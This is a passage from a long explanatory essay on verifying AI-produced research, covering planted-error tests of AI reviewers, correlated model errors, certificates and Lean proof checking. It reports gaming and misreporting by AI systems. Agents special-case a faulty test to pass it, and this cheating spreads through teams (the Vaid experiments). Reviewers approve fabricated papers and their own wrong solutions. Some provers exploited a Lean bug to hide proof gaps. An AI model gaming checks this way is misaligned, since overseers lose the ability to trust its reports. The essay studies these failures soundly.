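Hsu still rejected the local theory, arguing that even if distant operators commute at first, nonlinear evolution does not guarantee that they will continue to. Kajuri points out that this shows only that the theory might fail. Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, called the paper's central claim incorrect in a *Comment* (2026). Once the initial state is fixed, the fields evolve by an ordinary unitary operator, which preserves the commutation relations, so the local theory satisfies the condition. Diósi's *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026) gives a more general proof. Oppenheim and Diósi disagree about whether the local theory violates relativity or only permits faster-than-light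 signals once someone makes a measurement, but they agree that Hsu's argument fails. By November, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) treated Hsu's analysis as rebutted.

Hsu defended the work in a comment under Oppenheim's essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He noted that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the new condition even though its inventors believe it escapes the older objection, and suggested that the conditions may be "more powerful than you think". Kajuri also considers that result potentially useful, but raised another difficulty. In the late 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that, beyond two dimensions, moving a quantum field between arbitrary slices does not generally correspond to a unitary operator. Hsu replied that their result concerns distant slices, while his condition concerns tiny changes to a single slice.

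The equations had held up under a good deal of checking, but nobody had noticed that the condition tested a different property from the one in the paper's title, a failure of fidelity like the one in the blood-pressure trial. Oppenheim missed it too at first. In the original version of his essay, he called the paper unnecessary and its mathematics technically correct, and he added the more serious objection after a closer look. He also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. GPT-5.1 wrote that the paper contributed nothing new, but none of the three found the flaw until he pointed them towards it, when GPT-5.1 replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one".

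Hsu still recommends generate-and-verify, though he has never claimed that it makes experts unnecessary. In a companion article, he warned that non-experts who use AI at the frontier of research would probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

### How many errors models find

One flawed paper is weak evidence of how often models miss mistakes. The 2025 benchmark SPOT, an early attempt to measure this, used published papers with errors serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions. The models of the time missed most of these errors.

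The main tests of 2026 use planted errors, so the testers know what there is to find. Nguyen and colleagues altered papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They also built a checker, Skepthical, which runs code to test numbers, uses computer algebra to check equations, and retrieves cited papers.

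| Test | Papers | Best checker | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24, from eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Litvak | 10, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may do better.

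Inconsistent numbers are among the easiest errors for a model to find. In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 caught 91% of both the numerical errors, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, and the mathematical errors, such as a flipped sign or an equation whose units don't match. In astrophysics, it caught 80% of the numerical errors and 76% of the mathematical ones. Nguyen and colleagues reported a much lower detection rate for small changes to formulas, 47%, compared with 85% for flawed experiments or analyses. They ran the models without extended reasoning, which may partly explain the low rate. They also inspected 40 of their planted errors and found that seven were doubtful or not errors at all. Many of those seven were small numerical changes.

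The instructions matter almost as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models a one-sentence request for a referee report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini's share rose to 37%. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs to check the papers. It only read the papers when given the short request and found 29% of the errors, but with the long instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. A reader who pastes in a paper and asks whether it is correct may therefore get a much weaker check than the same model could provide.

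Even so, checking a paper with a second model is good value. Litvak's best checker cost about 30 cents a paper, so an author can afford to run it on every draft. Few referees would recalculate every percentage in a paper, but a model will do it as carefully on the fiftieth page as on the first. *AI for Auto-Research* cites a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The study found that AI reviewers could surpass the best human reviewers in some respects, though they also had recurring weaknesses. The same paper describes a randomised study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, where feedback from a model improved human referees' reviews in 89% of cases.

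A second AI model should be compared with the referees a paper would otherwise get, some of whom already hand the job to AI. A detection tool flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). But none of the three tests with planted errors gave the altered papers to human referees, so it isn't clear whether people would have found more than 71% of the errors.

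People and models also tend to notice different things. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on real conference papers, human referees wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues concerning the whole paper. The models wrote most of the comments on specific claims, experiments and formulas.

### False alarms

The percentages so far measure recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds. A checker can easily achieve perfect recall by flagging every line. If one line of a 200-line derivation is wrong, this checker will find the error, but only one of its 200 warnings will be right, and the reader will still have to go through all 200 lines. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, is 0.5%.

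An AI tool can find every relevant article while ruling out few of the irrelevant ones. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), three AI tools had to identify which of 102 articles discussed a weather pattern, the Spanish plume, in any depth. Every tool found all 18 that did, but only 21% of the articles picked by the least precise tool were correct, compared with 18% if it had picked all 102.

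A checker can also catch most planted errors and still give many false warnings on real papers. The automatic checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 fake citations and broken cross-references, but it produced about 65 findings per real paper. Another model classified a sample of 379 of these findings as 14% correct and 60% false, with the rest uncertain. Most of the false findings arose when the tool looked up references by title in papers that gave no standard identifiers.

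The best paper reviewers do much better. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the checkers on unaltered papers and had other models, with help from code, judge the warnings. Most of the systems were clearly wrong in less than 10% of their warnings, and Skepthical in 3% to 4%. Warnings about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. These papers probably contained few real mathematical errors, so few of these warnings could be correct, but the same will be true of most good papers that a reader wants to check.

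Precision is harder to measure than recall because someone has to investigate each warning. Litvak's best checker made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors. The other comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, but nobody has checked. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence on precision from a public version of OpenAIReview, whose users approved of 407 comments and disapproved of 283. A model classified the disapproved comments by likely reason, attributing 109 to false alarms and another 63 to authors dismissing correct points.

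### Fabricated papers in front of AI reviewers

Planted errors test whether a checker can find a mistake in an otherwise honest paper. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead tested checkers on studies that were entirely invented. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with made-up results, without running any experiments. It used tricks such as claiming enormous improvements or comparing the method only with weak alternatives. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers.

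Jiang and colleagues used 200 real ICLR submissions to set the score at which AI reviewers would accept a paper. At a threshold that would admit about 32% of real submissions, matching the conference's own rate, the AI reviewers accepted 67% of the papers that claimed enormous improvements. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted 82%, though no conference accepted the papers.

The reviewers sometimes flagged problems, but their warnings didn't reliably lower their scores. o3 raised integrity concerns about 38% of the papers with enormous improvements, then gave a third of those papers a score high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues also tested adding an explicit check for fabrication to the review, using 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. With the check, the share of papers o3 flagged rose from 51% to 84%, but the overall acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

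When o3 had to judge only whether a paper was fabricated, false alarms again became a problem. It caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones, and its overall accuracy was 57%. If one submission in ten were fabricated, a flag from o3 would raise the chance that a paper was fake from 10% to about 11%.

All three reviewers are now old models, and a stronger one would probably flag implausible results more often. But later work has found related weaknesses. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, a 2026 study of how AI authors and AI reviewers adapt to each other, cites evidence that rewording a paper without changing its content can alter the scores it gets from models. Ding and colleagues report that AI reviewers reward confident overclaiming and penalise authors who disclose risks. An author could therefore lose marks for admitting that forty patients had stopped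 taking the drug.

A better model also can't recover information that the paper leaves out. Invented numbers can be consistent with one another. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a test in which auditors looking for hidden flaws in AI-run research were right 54% of the time when they had only the manuscript, and 82% when they also had files from the work itself.

### Errors that every checker missed

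The models found Litvak's first set of planted errors at once, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The final set contained seven errors that no system found, all of them deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without that statement, the authors could have tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A careful referee would have asked about this, but none of the models flagged it.

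The blood-pressure paper would have the same kind of gap if it never mentioned the forty patients who stopped early. Nothing else in the paper would contradict the 12-point figure, so a model without the script would have to think to ask how many people had entered the trial.

Misrepresentations of other people's work are also hard to spot from the paper alone. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of the misrepresented citations, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, several models caught nearly 60%, apparently because their training had covered the literature. A model that relies on its training will probably do worst on recent or obscure work, where human readers are also least likely to notice a mistake.

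Using several models catches more errors than using one when the models miss different things. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in OpenAIReview together found 83% of the planted errors, compared with 72% for the best single model, and Litvak's systems together found 93 out of 100. But on the seven deletions, the models all missed the same thing, so consulting all of them would have told a reader no more than consulting one.

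## What agreement between AI models is worth

Those seven deletions are an extreme case. More often, a second checker catches some of what the first one missed, so its approval adds some evidence that the result is correct. How much it adds depends on how often the two checkers make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. Checker A passes 20% of the wrong claims, which is roughly what the best checkers let through in the tests with planted errors, and 95% of the right ones. That leaves 60 wrong claims and 665 right ones with A's approval, so the chance that an approved claim is wrong is

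60 / (60 + 665) = 8.3%.

Checker B has the same success rates, and its mistakes have nothing to do with A's. Of the claims that A approved, B passes 20% of the 60 wrong ones, or 12, and 95% of the 665 right ones, or about 632. The chance of error falls to

12 / (12 + 632) = 1.9%.

But perhaps B learned from much the same material as A and stumbles in the same places. B still passes only 60 of the 300 wrong claims, but 48 of those 60 are claims that A passed too. The chance of error is then

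48 / (48 + 632) = 7.1%.

B's approval has lowered the risk from 8.3% to 7.1%, while a reader who assumed independence would believe it was 1.9%.

In general, let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong before any check. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the shares of wrong claims that each checker passes, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on the shares of right ones, counting for each checker only the claims that all the earlier ones passed. After *n* approvals,

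chance of error = *p* *w*₁*w*₂…*w*ₙ / (*p* *w*₁*w*₂…*w*ₙ + (1 − *p*) *r*₁*r*₂…*r*ₙ).

It is easy to put the wrong value of *w*₂ into this formula. A benchmark that tests B alone gives 0.2 in both of the cases above. Finding the 0.8 requires testing A and B on the same wrong claims.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

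Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

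Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0.

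Comparing the programs would still have been worthwhile. Knight and Leveson counted 16,461 tests on which at least one program failed. On 15,206 of them only one program failed, so comparing its output with any other program's would have exposed the failure. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent shared failures. The method had stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering because writing several versions of a program was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are trying it again now that language models write code so cheaply.

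### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

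Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that accounts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. They calculated it for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. People may therefore come to rely on AI checkers as those checkers become more likely to make the same mistakes as the models they check.

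Another way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the usual estimate is

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The correlation between the models was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed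 on many items, so some of the models' "errors" are judgement calls. But *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a more practical task, labelling products for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge.

The errors of the strongest models in these studies overlapped the most. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although the three models came from different companies, their combined votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

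We can apply these correlations to the earlier example. If A and B each pass a share *w* of the wrong claims, and their misses have correlation ρ, then B passes a share *w* + ρ(1 − *w*) of the wrong claims that A passed.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Chance of error after both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers | 20% | 1.9% |
| 0.07 | A frontier model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 26% | 2.4% |
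| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 51% | 4.6% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 65% | 5.8% |
| 0.75 | The example above | 80% | 7.1% |

The table is only a rough guide, because these studies counted every kind of wrong judgement, including the rejection of good answers. The second row also overstates how well the small model catches errors, since in practice it would miss far more than 20% of them.

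None of these studies involved checking research papers, but the tests with planted errors come closer. In the one by Nguyen and colleagues, 17% of the errors were missed by all six models. Even if six independent checkers each missed half the errors, less than 2% would be missed by all of them. Some of the planted errors were doubtful, but only a large number of doubtful ones could explain the whole gap.

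### Models that check their own work

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the model that did the work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models judge their own solutions, those of related models, and those of models from other families. The problems came from nine sets with known answers, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured the benefit of a check as the share of approved solutions that were right minus the share of all solutions that were right. By this measure, Checker A in the example gains 21.7 points (91.7% − 70%).

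Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong solutions of their own or of a close relative. The strongest models may have already checked their solutions while writing them, so that a second check added little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions. The models in this study are small and now old, but people who work on research-level mathematics describe the same difficulty. *QED* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove open problems. The system first used one model to write proofs and, in a separate call, to verify them, but the model often missed subtle flaws in its own arguments.

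Running the same checker again doesn't help much either. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three baseline checkers, including GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.4, approved the same invalid proofs in trial after trial. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models that check mathematics are better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones, which is their main difficulty.

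A model might also favour its own work for reasons unrelated to shared mistakes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a test on medical questions in which every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names does not remove this bias, which shrank by about 8% when the judges could see which model had written each answer.

Researchers dispute how much of this is bias toward a model's own answers. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that simple comparisons don't separate bias from quality. When the judge's own answer is wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) replaces it with another model's wrong answer and tests whether the judge still votes for it. It finds that part of the apparent self-preference is uncertainty about the question. But Lu and colleagues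 knew which solutions were correct, so their finding that models approve too many of their own wrong solutions stands despite both objections.

### When every checker misreads the claim

So far, the checkers have at least been checking the right thing. They can also agree because they have all misunderstood the claim.

Suppose five models receive the claim about the blood-pressure drug and the complete data, and all five take "received the drug" to mean "took the full course". Each writes its own program, with no shared code and no arithmetic errors, and gets 12 instead of 8. A sixth model that interprets the phrase the same way will also get 12.

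This limits what more checkers can achieve. Suppose that 30 of the 300 wrong claims in the earlier example depend on a misreading that every model shares, and that the checkers miss errors in the other 270 independently. Each checker still passes 60 wrong claims in total. Among claims that two checkers approve, 5.0% are wrong. A third approval lowers this to 4.8%, but further approvals raise it, to 6.7% after ten. The share rises because every checker passes the 30 misread claims but mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones.

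Eigner and colleagues therefore hold that agreement between AI models is never evidence of fidelity, which is slightly too strong. If models tend to read a vague phrase in different ways, agreement among five of them makes it a bit more likely that their reading is the natural one. But the natural reading may not be what the author meant, and agreement between models can't show whether it is. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and used other AI models for most of the checking of meaning. Many of the translated statements were wrong.

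Models that share a false belief can miss an error, just as models that share a misreading can. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which presents tools for AI-assisted economic theory, warns that a proof will pass review if the model that proposes it and the model that attacks it both accept the same flawed lemma.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, which gives them another way to end up with the same mistake. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Most of them used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

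Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Agents working alone did this 7% of the time, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

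Vaid then added an AI reviewer, also GPT-5.6 Luna, which approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they arrived early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

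These experiments show what happens to the agents that do the work, but they don't show that reviewers become lenient when they belong to the team. The one reviewer that Vaid tested was strict with cheats, even though it was the same model as the workers, but a program that singles out one test input is easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a proof.

Even so, the results are a reason to keep checkers away from the producer's team. If four agents in a team report the same answer, three may have copied the first, so their agreement may amount to only one confirmation. A checker that reads the team's record also sees what the team has accepted before, and nobody has tested whether this changes its verdicts. Workers cheated much less after a clean start. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32%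 for those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Making checkers more independent

Using a checker from a different model family is the most thoroughly tested remedy, with mixed results. It helped in Lu and colleagues' experiments. In the *SynthAVE* panel, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

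Mixing leading models with small open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, made the votes much more independent. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models are also wrong more often. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel, though the mixed panel did better on a second dataset. A reader is probably best off using a weaker model to raise objections to look into, without giving it an equal vote.

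More complex ways of counting votes have helped little. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to better judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Hossain and colleagues built a program that picks a voting rule for each new dataset, and it picked simple majority voting on all eight outside datasets.

Hiding the producer's reasoning from the checker is sensible but less well tested. Eigner and colleagues give their auditor only the claim, the source and the final artefacts, so that it cannot rely on the producer's arguments. Experience with *QED* suggests that a separate session isn't enough if the same model does both jobs. But hiding too much weakens the check, since auditors find more flaws when they can see the files from the work as well as the manuscript. One compromise is to show the checker the producer's reasoning only after it has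 reached its own answer.

A stricter approach is to have each checker reimplement the work independently. In Eigner and colleagues' procedure, a person fixes the wording of the claim before any tool runs. Each tool then formulates the claim from that wording and never translates another tool's code, because translation could copy one misreading into all of them. The system also describes in plain words what each program checks, so that a person can compare this with the claim. For the drug trial, that description would read "the average fall among patients who completed the course", and a careful reader would notice that it covers only patients who finished. Eigner and colleagues have tried the procedure on only two claims. The 1986 experiment is better evidence for independent reimplementation in general, since most of the programs' failures were not shared. But it also shows that separate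 authors working from one specification will still make some of the same mistakes.

Planted errors can measure how well any of these remedies works. A tester could put 100 known errors into papers and run both checkers. If A missed 20 and B missed 16 of those 20, the overlap would be 80%, as in the example. Twenty is a small sample, so the true overlap could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and the chance of error after two approvals from about 5% to 8%. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar, a small set of trusted examples that shows how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

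Such a test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and most of the errors planted so far have been slips in numbers, formulas or reasoning. The tester has to plant a misreading to find out whether checkers share it. The tester could use the blood-pressure paper and its script, then count the models whose output includes a question about what happened to the other forty patients.

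## Certificates and machine-checked proofs

Shared blind spots matter much less when simple arithmetic can show whether a result is right. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving its two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them in a few minutes by multiplying, without having to repeat his search, understand his method or trust him.

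A certificate is extra output that lets a simple, trusted program confirm a result without repeating the work that found it. A certificate can show, for example, that no better answer exists. Suppose an AI system claims that *x* + *y* can't exceed 5 if 2*x* + *y* is at most 8 and *x* + 2*y* is at most 7. The values *x* = 3 and *y* = 2 show that 5 is possible. To show that no higher value is possible, the system only has to tell the reader to add the two limits, which gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 15, so *x* + *y* ≤ 5. A real planning problem of this kind may have thousands of limits, and the certificate then lists the weight to give each one before adding them.

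### Testing a matrix product with coin tosses

For some calculations, a checker can use a randomized test of the answer instead of a certificate. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test for matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that accounts for most of the computing in a language model.

Suppose a system multiplies two square grids, A and B, and reports that the product is C. The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which gives her a random list *r*. She multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times *r*. If C is correct, the two results always match.

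In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the system reports a matrix C with rows (4, 10) and (11, 19). If the coins give *r* = (1, 1), then B*r* = (2, 6), and both A(B*r*) and C*r* equal (14, 30), so the wrong product passes. If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), then A(B*r*) is (4, 10) but C*r* is (4, 11), which proves that the reported product is wrong.

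A wrong product can't pass more than half the time. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. The product passes only if every row of D*r* is zero, and row *i* is

*d* × *r*ⱼ + (terms that depend on the other coins).

Once the other coins have landed, the terms in brackets can't change. Turning *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. The chance of passing one round is therefore at most 1/2, and the chance of passing twenty is at most

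(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or less than one in a million. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of multiplying takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take about six billion.

Freivalds's bound holds for every wrong product, even one designed to deceive, as long as the system commits to C before the checker tosses her coins. She tosses new coins each time, so the twenty rounds are independent, unlike the answers of twenty AI models. Nobody can give a bound like this for checking by a second AI model. Freivalds's proof assumes exact arithmetic, so with rounded decimals the checker again has to choose a tolerance.

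The test also does not check whether A and B are correct. If a script in the blood-pressure trial added up the patients' readings as a matrix product, the product would pass every round even if forty patients were missing from the input.

### How a proof assistant works

A mathematical proof can itself be a certificate if someone writes it in enough detail for a program to check. In Lean, both the claim and the proof are code. Here is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with one way of proving it:

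```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg h1 (sq_nonneg (x - 1))]
```

The first two lines are the formal statement, which introduces a real number *x*, assumes that it is at least −1, and gives the inequality to prove. The third line notes that *x* + 1 is not negative. The last line uses the fact that (*x* − 1)² is never negative either, so the product (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², which expands to the cubic, can't be negative.

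The Lean commands `linarith` and `nlinarith` call search programs that fill in the small steps of a proof. These programs are complicated and may have bugs, so Lean requires them to produce a complete low-level proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step. Naskrecki, in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, describes the resulting guarantee as absolute relative to the kernel, but warns that a green checkmark "can still certify the wrong theorem".

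Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An author can add more, for example to assume an earlier theorem that would take too long to formalise. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, doesn't rule this out but warns that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful in drafts. If an author replaced the last two lines of the example with `sorry`, the file would still compile, though with a warning. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and that list shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a project on fluid flow, reports that its four main theorems use only the standard axioms and no `sorry`. It also lists what it does not claim,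 including that the solutions it constructs are smooth or unique.

### What acceptance guarantees

A reader who receives a Lean file from a stranger should do more than compile it and look for warnings. Lean's *Comparator* program compares the file with a "challenge" file, which contains the statement and a gap marker in place of the proof. The reader writes the challenge file or gets it from someone she trusts. Comparator checks that the stranger's file proves the same statement and uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Hatfield (2026) described checking AI-generated proofs partly by banning 19 words, including `sorry`. Another member of the Lean community replied that Comparator was the recommended method.

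The safeguards respond to real problems, several of them listed in the discussion that Rute started.

| Weakness | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden gap | A bug in an older version of Lean let a failed search insert a gap marker without a warning, and some proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 exploited it | Print the list of axioms |
| A shortcut around the kernel | Olympiad proofs from the company Harmonic used a command that relies on compiled code; an expert reviewed each use and judged it fine | Permit only the standard axioms |
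| A bug in the kernel | Mario Carneiro found one in May 2025, and Lean's developers fixed it | Run a second kernel as well |
| A definition left open | Asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, a solver defines the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" | Have someone read the definition |

Comparator's guarantee also depends on the operating system, the hardware, and the sandbox that keeps the stranger's code away from the challenge file. A reader who has already compiled the stranger's file outside the sandbox may have lost the guarantee, because the code could have altered the challenge. These risks are much smaller than the risk of relying on a checker that misses a quarter of the errors. If Comparator accepts the file and the kernel is sound, the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms.

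### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing a formal proof was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, so few mathematicians did it for new results. AI models have removed most of that labour. The best-known example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time.

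OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof on 8 September. An internal system found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. OpenAI proved C and D. Statement C is that, for a fluid filling all of space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. Statement D is similar, but for a space that repeats periodically. OpenAI's public repository of Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains both results for every positive viscosity, along with instructions for checking them in Comparator.

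Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. That confidence is reasonable because an expert can compare a short formal statement with statement C without reading the proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in the work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had announced related results hours earlier.

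The formal theorem is proved, but mathematicians have questioned whether it answers what they wanted to know. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that most experts were interested in a fluid with no external force, whereas OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived force. Later that month, three other mathematicians proved that the breakdown disappears if the force is removed, so the method can't be extended to the unforced problem. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, though he agreed that the Clay problem was settled.

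This is a gap in fidelity, although nobody mistranslated anything. The official description of the Clay problem, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, allows an external force, so OpenAI did settle the problem by proving statement C. Nobody has yet proved that a fluid can break down without an external force, but a reader told that OpenAI settled the Clay problem could easily think this had been proved.

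### Whether Lean checked the written proof

OpenAI published a conventional paper of more than 120 pages alongside the code, and described the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that Lean did not check OpenAI's paper. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but say that it does so with a different proof, so Lean's acceptance of that proof does not guarantee the written one. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

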